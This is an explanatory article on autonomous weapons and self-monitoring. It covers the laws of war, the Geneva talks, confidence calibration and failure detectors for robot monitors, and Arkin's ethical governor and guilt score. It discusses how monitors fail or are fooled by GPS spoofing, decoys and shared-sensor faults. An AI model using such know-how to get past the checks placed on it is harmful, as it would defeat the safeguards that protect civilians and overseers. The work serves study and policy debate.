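# Autonomous weapons that monitor themselves and the debate over meaningful human control

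## Autonomous weapons and the rules that govern attacks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Navies have used such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Autonomy is now spreading to weapons that travel and search wide areas for targets on land, where civilians may be nearby. Some engineers and governments propose that these weapons should also estimate whether they are working properly, test a planned attack against a set of rules, and hold fire or shut down when something is wrong. Critics doubt that restraint built into a machine can replace a person's control over it.

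The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines these weapons in much the same way. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how they work. Sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target. The person who switched the weapon on therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and much military AI falls outside the definition. The US military's Project Maven, for example, marks objects in drone video and satellite images for human analysts but applies no force itself.

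### One engagement, from activation to impact

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a flying warhead that circles over an area while it searches for air-defence radars to strike. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) uses the manufacturer's description to work out who does what in a Harpy attack.

| Stage | What happens | Who or what does it |
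|---|---|---|
| Choosing the category | Commanders and lawyers decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets | People |
| Building the profile | Specialists assemble a library of hostile radar signatures and fix how certain a match must be | People |
| Activation | The crew programs a search area and launches the weapon | People |
| Search | The weapon flies to the area, orbits and picks up radar emissions | Sensors and software |
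| Identification | The weapon compares each emission with the library | Software |
| Selection | The weapon treats a match as approval to attack | Software |
| Attack | The weapon dives onto the radar, and aborts if the radar stops emitting before impact | Sensors and software |

People do a lot of work here, all of it before launch. The crew does not need to know where any radar is, or even whether the area contains one.

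Armed forces normally choose a target in stages. In NATO's procedure, headquarters staff narrow a pool of candidates over days or weeks, applying political, military, intelligence and legal tests. Just before the attack, somebody must make a "positive identification", confirming that the object about to be hit is the one headquarters approved. The Harpy's software performs its own version of that last step on an object that no person has looked at.

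Sari divides the checking of a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal category, and confirming that the particular object belongs to that category. Harpy's users settle the legal category in advance and leave the other three tasks wholly or partly to the machine. Sari considers the machine's share modest because the emission its sensors detect is also the feature that defines the category. Recognising vehicles by sight is harder because the weapon must use learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, and its reliability is limited by how closely the two correspond.

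### In, on and out of the loop

Writers often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human in the loop, a person selects or approves each target before the weapon strikes. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack unaided, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

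The US Department of Defense's definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes those that operators can supervise and override. Lundgren and Wood (2026) take this definition as the standard one in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The department calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" only if it is meant to engage just the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

On that scale the Phalanx has a human on the loop. It searches for, evaluates and tracks threats, fires, and assesses the result without operator input, though a crew member can call off the engagement. The Harpy, described above, has a human out of the loop. Drones with terminal guidance are harder to place. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses "last mile targeting", in which software takes over the final stretch of an attack, sometimes because the drone has lost contact with its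 operator. Such a weapon is semi-autonomous if the software only steers towards a particular vehicle the operator had already picked out, but not if the software may look for another vehicle when the first has gone.

That difference can depend on a setting. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition with automatic target recognition, normally attacks a target assigned by a pilot. Its maker, Rafael, has said that the user's policy determines whether the weapon may strike something else when it cannot find that target. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for Congress by the US Congressional Research Service in 2016, similarly describes autonomy as depending on how precisely people specify the target and how freely the machine may act, so a single weapon can operate at different levels of autonomy.

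There is still disagreement about which weapons count as autonomous. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a mine explodes without anyone deciding that it should. Sari excludes them, arguing that a mine only reacts to contact or proximity and never compares potential targets.

According to the ICRC, armed forces now typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians and nearly always under human supervision. The organisation also sees these practices loosening. Writers most often cite a case from Libya in March 2020, when Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions reportedly attacked retreating forces. A United Nations panel of experts said the munitions had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari cautions that the panel's account, even if taken at face value, does not show that the weapons selected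 their targets entirely on board.

### Three rules for every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places its duties on people and on the parties to a conflict. Three of its rules govern each attack.

*Distinction* allows attacks on combatants and military objectives but not on civilians or civilian objects. A civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only until that use ends.

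*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, a commander may not destroy one parked army lorry if the only way to do it is to bring down the crowded block of flats beside it.

The rule of *precautions in attack* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a school bus pulls up next to the target while a missile is in flight, the crew must divert the missile if they still can.

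Of these rules, distinction comes closest to something a machine could measure, at least for what lawyers call military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These have signatures that sensors can detect, and they seldom become civilian objects quickly. Most other things become targets only through their location, purpose or use, such as a hill, a hotel full of troops, or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A sensor can detect the bridge but not what the enemy intends to do with it.

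People are even harder to classify. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier laying down a weapon and raising both hands, who can look in sensor data like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. A white flag is also ambiguous, because Belgium and France treat it as surrender while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base keeps legal protection if the motive is private profit but temporarily loses it if the theft is meant to help the enemy.

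Software can measure some of what a proportionality judgment requires. It can estimate how far fragments will fly, or count the people in a camera image. But deciding whether the harm is excessive means weighing it against the target's military value, and there is no common unit for a destroyed radar and a dead bystander. Destroying the radar may also matter greatly on the morning of an air raid and hardly at all a week later. The lawyers whom Sari surveys agree almost unanimously that this weighing is among the hardest parts of the law to automate.

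Taking precautions involves both facts and judgement. An instrument can detect whether a radar is still transmitting, but deciding whether a further check is "feasible" requires weighing military and humanitarian considerations together. The law also sets no single standard for how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari finds that Britain's manual gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial", Norway's test is whether the target is more likely than not lawful, and France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Whoever sets the matching threshold in a weapon's software is therefore choosing a number for a standard that remains unsettled.

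The ICRC and Sari also disagree about when users must check that an attack is lawful. The ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation. Before activating it, users must therefore satisfy themselves that every strike it could make will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time that it is active. They can do this only with tight limits on targets, area and duration. Sari objects that nobody can finish verifying a target that the weapon has yet to find, so part of the duty remains after launch. If so, a person or a machine must keep checking during the flight, which gives self-monitoring a legal function. On the ICRC's view, self-monitoring can at most support a judgement that people have already made.

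### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires states to review new weapons long before any battle. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's acquisition rules call for legal review too.

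Reviewing a rifle or a shell is fairly routine. For an autonomous weapon, reviewers have to foresee how it will behave in its normal or expected conditions of use, and the ICRC argues that they can do so only if its workings are understandable, predictable and explainable. The Congressional Research Service warned that lawyers might need technical help, or even simulations, that ordinary reviews had never required. The state must also review a weapon again whenever it is modified, including when machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. A component that can halt an attack also affects engagement, so reviewers have more to examine in a self-monitoring weapon.

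### The Geneva talks

The main international forum for these questions is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols. Existing protocols restrict mines, booby-traps and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers, and members can add new ones. Members agreed in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons, held expert meetings from 2014, and later gave the work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) made up of national delegations. Since 2023 the group's mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), has been to formulate, "by consensus", elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

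Consensus means that any delegation can block a text, however large the majority in favor. In 2021, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group met three times and could not agree on how to record its conclusions. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft that the Dutch chair revised from session to session, carries the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". By September 2026 more than 70 states regarded the elements in the draft as a basis for negotiating an instrument, but they could not open negotiations in the group without consensus.

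The method gives every government a reason to stay in the negotiations, and governments can accept a text while putting their own reading of it on record. The group adopted its final report in September 2026, with an agreed description of the weapons. Lundgren and Wood find that description close to the American one. Türkiye accepted the report, but its delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to human judgement and control created no new legal standard. The report was due before the treaty's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026.

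### A weapon that holds fire

The Harpy's automatic abort is already a very simple form of restraint. It responds to a missing signal, without assessing whether the attack has become unlawful. Sari describes a more ambitious possibility, programming a weapon to disengage as soon as it detects anything that might put civilians at risk. The weapon would then never need to make a proportionality judgement, but it would also abandon many attacks that the law permits, and armed forces might find it of little use. It would still have to detect the risk, which it may fail to do if it misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier.

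The ICRC wants an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism in any weapon that no one can switch off in time. It also holds that such features alone do not fulfil the user's duty to take precautions. A weapon that can detect its own errors and hold fire raises the questions of how much human control is still needed and how anyone would know that this safeguard works.

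## What it means for a weapon to monitor itself

Self-monitoring is a system's measurement of its own condition, competence, conduct or effects while it operates. A weapon that only monitors itself could record that its camera has fogged over and attack anyway. In self-regulation, the system also changes or restrains its behaviour in response to those measurements. The computer scientists Cox and Raja make the same distinction in *Metareasoning*, where they divide a machine's reasoning about its own reasoning into "introspective monitoring" and "meta-level control". The component that does the checking, the monitor, is distinct from the targeting system it checks, though both may run on one processor and use the same camera.

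Five different things go under the name of self-monitoring, and a weapon can have any one of them without the rest.

| Kind | What it measures | How | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health check | The weapon's parts and communication links | Built-in tests compare readings with a normal range | Refusal to arm, a flight home, a fault report |
| Self-assessment of competence | The chance that the weapon is doing its present task correctly | A confidence score, or a measure of how unfamiliar the sensor data are | Holding fire, a second look, a request for help |
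| Limit check | A planned action | Comparison with a permitted area, period and list of target types | A block on the attack |
| Effect check | The results of actions so far | Comparison of predicted with actual readings | A new plan, a pause or a second strike |
| Self-termination | A condition for ending the mission, such as elapsed time | A timer, a fuze or a signal from another check | Permanent loss of the ability to attack |

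### From battery tests to self-destruction

Health checks are the most ordinary form of self-monitoring. When a weapon powers up, a built-in test may compare the battery voltage or the signal from the fuze with limits the designers chose, and keep the weapon unarmed if a reading falls outside them. Unmanned aircraft also check their radio links. Most have a procedure for a lost link, according to *JDP 0-30.2*, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft. The aircraft may circle or climb to regain the signal, return to base, or fly to a safe area for recovery.

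A health check does not show whether a target is lawful, and a weapon in perfect working order can attack a school bus. Different weapons can also respond to the same reading in opposite ways. A remotely piloted aircraft that loses its link may fly home, but in some of the "last mile" drones described earlier, software takes over to finish the attack.

A limit check concerns what the weapon is about to do. Software compares the weapon's position with a permitted area, the clock with a permitted period, and the label on a detected object with a list of permitted targets. These comparisons are simple and easy to inspect, but each relies on an input that may be wrong. If an enemy broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, the weapon can pass the area check while it is far outside the area. A bus mislabelled as a permitted target will pass the target check. The Harpy's library of radar signatures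 has the same weakness. Sharkey (2012), who argues for banning such weapons in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, points out that the Harpy cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor" that would extend limit checks to encoded rules of war.

An effect check compares what the system expected to happen with what its sensors then detect. *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement* describes a "metacognitive loop" with three steps: notice that something is amiss, assess the anomaly, and guide a solution into place. Its example is a driverless vehicle in a DARPA race that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not detect. Comparing the vehicle's expected progress with its actual progress could still have exposed the problem.

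Checking the effect of an attack suits a gun like the Phalanx, which fires repeatedly and assesses the result of its own fire. A loitering munition destroys its sensors on impact, so a person or another drone has to look at the damage. The check may also lead to more force, because a radar that is still transmitting after the explosion is a reason to send a second warhead.

Self-termination is mainly a response that any of the other checks can trigger. A weapon may blow itself up (self-destruction), stop working when a vital component such as a battery runs out (self-deactivation), or disable its own firing mechanism while staying intact (self-neutralisation). These mechanisms sometimes fail.

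### How a machine estimates its own competence

A weapon that is working properly and inside its permitted area may still perform its task poorly, for instance because its software was trained to recognise vehicles in summer conditions and it is now snowing. Self-assessment is the attempt to detect this. Most current research on it comes from robotics and concerns unarmed machines.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, worked on the problem in its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme. DARPA (2019) said when announcing the programme that autonomous systems could not report in real time when weather or lighting changed how well they worked. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* gives the schedule as three years of research and one of demonstrations. The programme has ended, and DARPA's *CAML* page describes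 its aims, which included helping operators decide how much autonomy to grant a machine, but gives no results.

A fairly direct method is to measure how familiar the surroundings are. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, built a monitor that first checks whether the robot is in a known environment. If it is, the monitor estimates competence from earlier experience there; otherwise it asks a person. Their reason for this design is that deep-learning models are often overconfident in places where they perform badly.

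Familiarity is only part of competence, and Israelsen (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, breaks the estimate into five factors:

- outcome assessment, or how good the results of the present plan are likely to be
- solver quality, or how well the planning algorithm copes with this sort of problem
- model quality, or how closely the machine's internal model matches the world
- alignment quality, or how well the machine's objective matches what its user wants
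- past experience with similar tasks

Under this method, a weapon's "self-confidence" is the calculated probability that it will meet a standard, which an evaluator has to specify. If the standard is "hit the object labelled as a tank", a high score is little evidence that the object is a tank.

### Calibration

Confidence estimates are *calibrated* when they match how often the software is correct. Of the detections it marks as 90% certain, nine in ten should be correct. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value of p. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each bin, and averaging the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect and 0.1 means an average gap of ten percentage points.

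In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) report what they call the first study of calibration in a new class of robot software that turns camera images and written instructions directly into movements. They found that the models' confidence estimates were miscalibrated and proposed two remedies, one of which was to give the model several wordings of the same instruction.

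A weapon's monitor needs to be calibrated, but it also needs to give wrong detections lower confidence than right ones. Suppose that 90% of a weapon's detections are right. A monitor that attaches "90%" to every detection is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't indicate which detections are wrong. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of constant guess on simulated robot tasks. The constant guess had the lowest calibration error of the four methods compared, 0.017, against 0.062 for the paper's own method. But it scored only 0.5, the same as chance, on ranking failed attempts as riskier than successful ones, while the paper's method scored 0.876. A manufacturer who quotes only the calibration error therefore has not shown that the monitor can identify mistakes.

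Their method measures how familiar a robot's internal state is. The researchers pair each moment from a set of successful demonstrations with a random string of +1s and −1s, then train a small network to predict the string from the robot's internal state at that moment. The network can reproduce the string for a state that occurs only once, but a state that occurs n times has n conflicting strings, and the best the network can do is predict their average. Because the pluses and minuses mostly cancel, the average squared size of each entry falls to 1/n, so larger outputs indicate rarer states. The researchers then use recorded successes and failures to convert these scores into probabilities.

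The method assumes that a robot is more likely to succeed in states that resemble earlier successes. That is reasonable for picking up a cup but less safe for a weapon, because a decoy tank is designed to look familiar, and a civilian lorry may also look familiar if the army drives the same model.

Huang and colleagues ran 151 trials of three tasks on a real robot arm. The robot put a cup on a table in 48 of 50 attempts but folded a towel in only 24 of 48. The estimates had an average calibration error of 0.10 and were least accurate for the towel, at 0.16, where accurate estimates were most needed.

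They also tested whether low confidence was a good time to call for help. In 300 simulated trials, the robot succeeded 88.7% of the time unaided. Success rose to 94.7% when a more expert controller briefly took over in the 10% of trials with the lowest confidence, but only to 89.7% when it took over in a similar share of randomly chosen trials. This is encouraging, but the researchers identified the low-confidence trials afterwards from complete recordings, which a monitor would not have in the middle of a task. More takeovers also did not always bring more success. The success rate was 92% with takeovers in 30% of trials.

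### Choosing the abort threshold

A monitor needs a threshold to turn a score into an action. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) shows the usual arrangement, in which the monitor calculates how far the robot's recent behaviour deviates from normal successful operation and raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold derived from successful runs. A stricter threshold stops more mistakes but also more correct actions.

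Elementary decision theory can help decide where to set the limit. Let p be the probability that a detection is correct, V the value of hitting a correct target, and C the harm of hitting a wrong one. Attacking is better on average than holding fire only if pV > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + V). If hitting a wrong target is nine times as bad as missing a correct one, the weapon should attack only above 90% confidence, and if it is 99 times as bad, only above 99%.

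There is no agreed way to assign values to C and V for a real attack, for the same reasons that make proportionality hard to automate. But anyone who sets a threshold implies a ratio between them, even unintentionally. The right ratio also varies with the mission. When a missile is approaching a ship, the crew may die if the weapon holds fire, so the threshold should be lower than for a drone searching for parked lorries. The formula also works only if the software's confidence is calibrated. If identifications made with 99% confidence are right only 80% of the time, the weapon will attack many objects that the formula would rule out if the confidence were accurate.

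Robotics researchers often set the limit differently, using a technique called conformal prediction. They run the monitor on successful trials and choose a limit that only a small share of them, say one in ten, would cross. This controls the rate of false alarms, provided that later conditions resemble the trials, but it does not control how many real failures the monitor misses. That guarantee may suit a factory owner who wants to avoid needless stoppages, but people living near a weapon's target would prefer a guarantee about missed failures.

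A monitor can also combine several warning signs. The system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions are also unusually scattered. Requiring both signs reduced false alarms, and the system still predicted 91% of failures. The paper recommends accepting either sign alone when a failure could endanger people, since this catches more failures and catches them sooner. By that reasoning, a weapon should stop on a single warning, and its users should expect it to abandon more lawful attacks.

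### One thousand detections, then a change in the weather

In a hypothetical example, a weapon's targeting software makes 1,000 detections, of which 100 are wrong. Its monitor stops 90% of the wrong ones and mistakenly stops 10% of the right ones. Conditions then change so that half of the detections are wrong, and the monitor stops only 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
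|---|---|---|
| Right detections | 900 | 500 |
| Wrong detections | 100 | 500 |
| Right detections that lead to attacks | 810 | 450 |
| Wrong detections that lead to attacks | 10 | 200 |
| All attacks | 820 | 650 |
| Share of attacks that are wrong | 1.2% | 31% |

The monitor does very well in familiar conditions, where 10% of attacks would have been wrong without it. In changed conditions it still helps, but nearly a third of attacks hit something they should not, compared with 50% without it.

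The share of wrong attacks rose from 1.2% to 31% because the input got worse and the monitor's success rate fell. If the monitor had kept its 90% success rate, 50 of 500 attacks would have been wrong, or 10%. The worse input therefore accounts for the rise from 1.2% to 10%, and the monitor's decline accounts for the rise from 10% to 31%. A tester who reports only that a monitor "catches 90% of errors" has not said how often the weapon will attack the wrong target.

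The targeting software and its monitor are likely to become less reliable at the same time. Fog that blurs the image for the targeting software also blurs it for a monitor that uses the same camera. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault or condition makes both a system and the monitor meant to catch its errors fail.

The monitor held fire 180 times in familiar conditions and 350 times in changed ones. An operator who saw the rate of aborted attacks nearly double could suspect that something was wrong and suspend the whole mission, even without knowing which attacks were mistaken. The operator would need a working link to the weapon and enough detections to notice the change.

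The percentages are made up, but robots do face this problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis on robot monitors, says that robots in the real world will inevitably encounter conditions where their behaviour becomes unreliable. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), partly funded by DARPA, measured how well monitors work in such conditions. It tested an existing failure detector on a robot arm in scenes that differed from those used to set it up, with clutter, changed lighting, new objects and new tasks. It used a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

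With one robot-control model, the detector scored 0.41, while a detector that always raised the alarm would have scored 0.73. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the detector's training data raised its score to 0.58. With a second control model, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for constant alarms.

These figures somewhat understate how well the detector worked. They are averages over nine threshold settings, including some that nobody would choose, and constant alarms score well only because the robot failed so often. The researchers also had only a few dozen real runs to train on. In simulation, with far more data, a detector of the original design scored 0.71 with the first control model, compared with 0.53 for constant alarms. Simulated runs are easier to collect, and they also helped on the physical robot. A detector trained in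 simulation, with its threshold then set on altered real scenes, did better there than one that relied only on the small set of real runs.

Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their improvement depends on anticipating the likely changes, and that an unforeseen change may still degrade the detector. Their robot encountered plush toys and black tablecloths, whereas a weapon faces an opponent who is trying to find a change its designers did not anticipate.

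### Self-awareness, learning and supervision

None of the mechanisms described so far requires a machine to be aware of anything, though official documents have sometimes suggested otherwise. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence's *JDN 2/11*, a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, stated that autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware". It required them to match a human's understanding of a situation and to respond to events at least as well as a crewed aircraft. It classed a system that merely followed rules as "automated", however complicated the rules.

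By that standard, a drone could have all five kinds of self-monitoring and still not be autonomous. The note concluded that no unmanned aircraft in service or development qualified. Its 2017 replacement, the doctrine with the lost-link procedures, still defined an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction", but without the accompanying remark about self-awareness. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Air Power* (2022) replaced that doctrine and adopted NATO's wording, in which an autonomous system "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters". A person always helps set the parameters for British weapons. In February 2026 the ministry used an even looser description, quoted in techUK's *Call for evidence* (2026): platforms that can "sense, decide, and act with some degree of independent decision making".

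Critics had objected that the old definition was too strict. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told Parliament that it was possibly unattainable and inconsistent with other states' definitions. Lundgren and Wood suspect a political purpose, because a government that defines autonomous weapons so strictly can truthfully promise not to build any. Under that definition, a weapon that selects and attacks targets unaided would not have counted as autonomous if it was not self-aware.

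American researchers used the word more loosely. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, admitted that the field was only beginning to work out what the word meant. In 2009 DARPA proposed a Self-Explanation Learning Framework, or SELF, under Michael Cox, who had written on metareasoning. The Register's *DARPA seeks self-aware AI robot mega-tanks*, a facetious report, quotes his slides: "Without a model of self, cognitive systems remain brittle". The goal was software that could reason about its own reasoning, explain its failures and repair itself, with armoured combat and air missions as early uses. "Self" here meant a model of the system's own workings. The slides listed better performance and better-founded trust from users as benefits, but not restraint in the use of force.

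Sharkey warns against this kind of vocabulary. He borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names, such as "UNDERSTAND", that described what they hoped the programs would do. In Sharkey's own example, a court orders the owner of a care home to install a thermostat so that the residents stay warm. The thermostat regulates the temperature, but nobody would call it ethical. The moral decision belonged to the people who had it installed. Likewise, a weapon that "recognises its limits" has a number and a threshold that people chose.

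A weapon can monitor itself without machine learning, since its monitor may be a clock rather than a trained neural network. A trained network can also have its settings fixed before launch, so that it no longer learns in the field. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that keeps learning in use, and might alter its own program, almost certainly could not pass the testing that the law requires. Self-repair of the kind SELF promised would face the same difficulty, since the repaired weapon would no longer be the one the reviewers examined.

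A weapon monitors itself when it does the checking, rather than an outside supervisor. If a person at a ground station watches the drone's video and calls off an attack, the drone has not monitored itself. Many designs combine self-monitoring with outside supervision, like the robot that asks for human help in unfamiliar places. An outside supervisor may know things that the weapon's sensors can't measure, for example from a radio report that a village has not been evacuated. But the weapon can't get help while the enemy is jamming the radio, so designers must also decide what it does if nobody answers.

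### Three borderline weapons

A landmine with a timer that destroys it after thirty days is an example of self-termination. The timer measures only how long the mine has been armed, not whether the mine works or who is standing on it. The mine is as dangerous to a child on the twenty-ninth day as on the first. Lawyers disagree over whether mines are autonomous weapons, but the classification doesn't change how the timer works.

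A missile that aborts when it finds no target also regulates itself, though in a limited way. It compares the result of its search with what its mission requires and ends the mission when time or fuel runs short. This is self-termination only if the missile then destroys itself, rather than flying home to be used again. The abort gives no protection against a false detection. If the software classifies a tractor as a rocket launcher, it registers a target and the condition for aborting is never met. Catching that error would also require a competence check.

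A drone that rewrites its own search plan is the hardest to classify. If it changes course because a road is blocked, it is reacting to the world, as any navigation program does, but if it does so because its images have become too blurred to identify vehicles, it is regulating itself in response to self-assessment. Neither change necessarily involves learning, because the drone can change its route without changing its program. Nor does either necessarily make the drone more restrained. Flying lower for a clearer picture may reduce mistakes, but extending the search into the next valley could bring it over a town that its operators never considered. A limit check can prevent this only if the planning software cannot rewrite the permitted area.

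## Machines built to check their own conduct

Between 2006 and 2009, Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology designed software to keep an armed robot within the laws of war. Its best-known part is the ethical governor mentioned earlier. The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, far less than Arkin's previous military grants, according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), calls the result an artificial "conscience".

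The governor tests an attack before the weapon fires. The ethical adaptor takes weapons away from the robot if an attack does more harm than the software predicted. The responsibility advisor explains the rules to the people who launch the robot and handles any attempt to overrule it. Arkin's team built prototypes of all three in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. Popular Science's *Ethics Training For Deadly Drones* (2009) reported that the project did not aim to produce software for actual robots. In a technical report, Arkin called the first steps "very preliminary", and the security writer Schneier reproduced the report's conclusions in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008).

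### How the governor blocks an attack

The governor is named after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within safe bounds. It sits between the weapons and the robot's ordinary control software, which proposes actions. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner require the governor to ensure that the robot never carries out an unethical lethal action. It does so by replacing any such proposal with an acceptable alternative or with no action.

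Each rule is a record that the designers call a constraint. The record states whether the rule forbids or requires force, where the rule comes from, whether it is switched on for this mission, and what it means in plain language. It also contains a logical formula that the software can evaluate. For the rule that protects cultural property, the formula is:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

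This condition is met when the software has identified an enemy target near a cultural landmark. The software stores rules from the laws of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. It stores the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may open fire, in short-term memory for one mission at a time.

When the control software proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

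1. It takes a label for each object, such as "combatant", from the robot's perception software, along with a measure of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not attack, though it can move to get a better view.
2. It turns the sensor data and map data into true-or-false statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted area or near a medical facility.
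3. It evaluates every active prohibition. If a single one is true, the attack stops. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the software changes its status to noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
4. It evaluates the obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". At least one must be true.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm within a limit.

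If any step fails, a gate between the control software and the weapons stays shut. The robot continues its mission, and the operator receives the rule that blocked the attack.

The fourth step is stricter than the law, because the governor blocks even a lawful attack if no order requires it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan chose this rule in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* so that every use of force would trace back to an instruction somebody had approved.

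The fifth step is the governor's version of proportionality. Each target has a level of military necessity from 1 to 5, and a table gives the collateral damage that each level allows: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The software therefore looks up an answer that somebody entered earlier instead of weighing civilian lives against military advantage. The prototype's entries were hypothetical, but the one for level 5 is troubling. The law always limits collateral damage, but this entry sets no upper limit because "high" is the top category of harm.

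The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. In the prototype's invented figures for a small convoy, a chain gun had a 2% chance of success, a Hellfire missile 20% and a 500-pound guided bomb 90%. For every release point from which the bomb would destroy the target, the software checks the prohibitions again and estimates the casualties and damage, then keeps the least harmful point. It tries a less effective weapon only if even that point exceeds the limit. If no weapon passes, the robot holds fire.

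The order in which the software considers weapons matters because it stops at the first one whose harm is tolerable. If the table allows low collateral damage, the software will pick a bomb that may kill one bystander without checking whether a missile would kill none. Arkin and colleagues invoke the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to deliberately reduce civilian deaths as far as possible, but the prototype's search does not meet that standard.

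In one demonstration, a simulated drone flew over enemy fighters at a funeral. The team had set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so it ordered a strike. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, which the rules prohibited attacking. The scenario recreates an event in Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces, without such software, declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. Popular Science noted that this case was easy to program and that many of the other missions Arkin chose had far less clear-cut rules.

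### The guilt score

The governor can only block harm that it predicts. The ethical adaptor responds when the harm turns out worse, which makes it an effect check in the terms used earlier. Its arithmetic comes from a psychological model that Smits and De Boeck published in 2003 to predict whether a person will feel guilty:

logit(Pᵢⱼ) = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i feels guilty in situation j, and the logit, ln[P/(1 − P)], converts that probability into a number that can take any real value. The term βⱼ is the situation's power to induce guilt, θᵢ is the person's guilt threshold, and aⱼ is a weight for the situation. The guilt-inducing power is a sum of components βⱼₖ with weights σₖ, plus an adjustment τ, so βⱼ = Σₖ σₖβⱼₖ + τ.

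Arkin's team kept the right-hand side of the original equation and replaced the left, so that Guiltᵢⱼ = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ). The software adds the resulting amount of guilt to a running total. Because the equation now calculates something different, any success the original model has in predicting people's feelings is not evidence that the robot's score measures anything useful.

After each attack the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors, reports from ground commanders and any other intelligence. Guilt accrues if the observed damage of some type, dᵢ, exceeds the forecast, d̂ᵢ, by more than a tolerance: dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ. Criticism from an operator can also raise the score. The test used these weights:

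| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

The factor aⱼ was 1 for a mission of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

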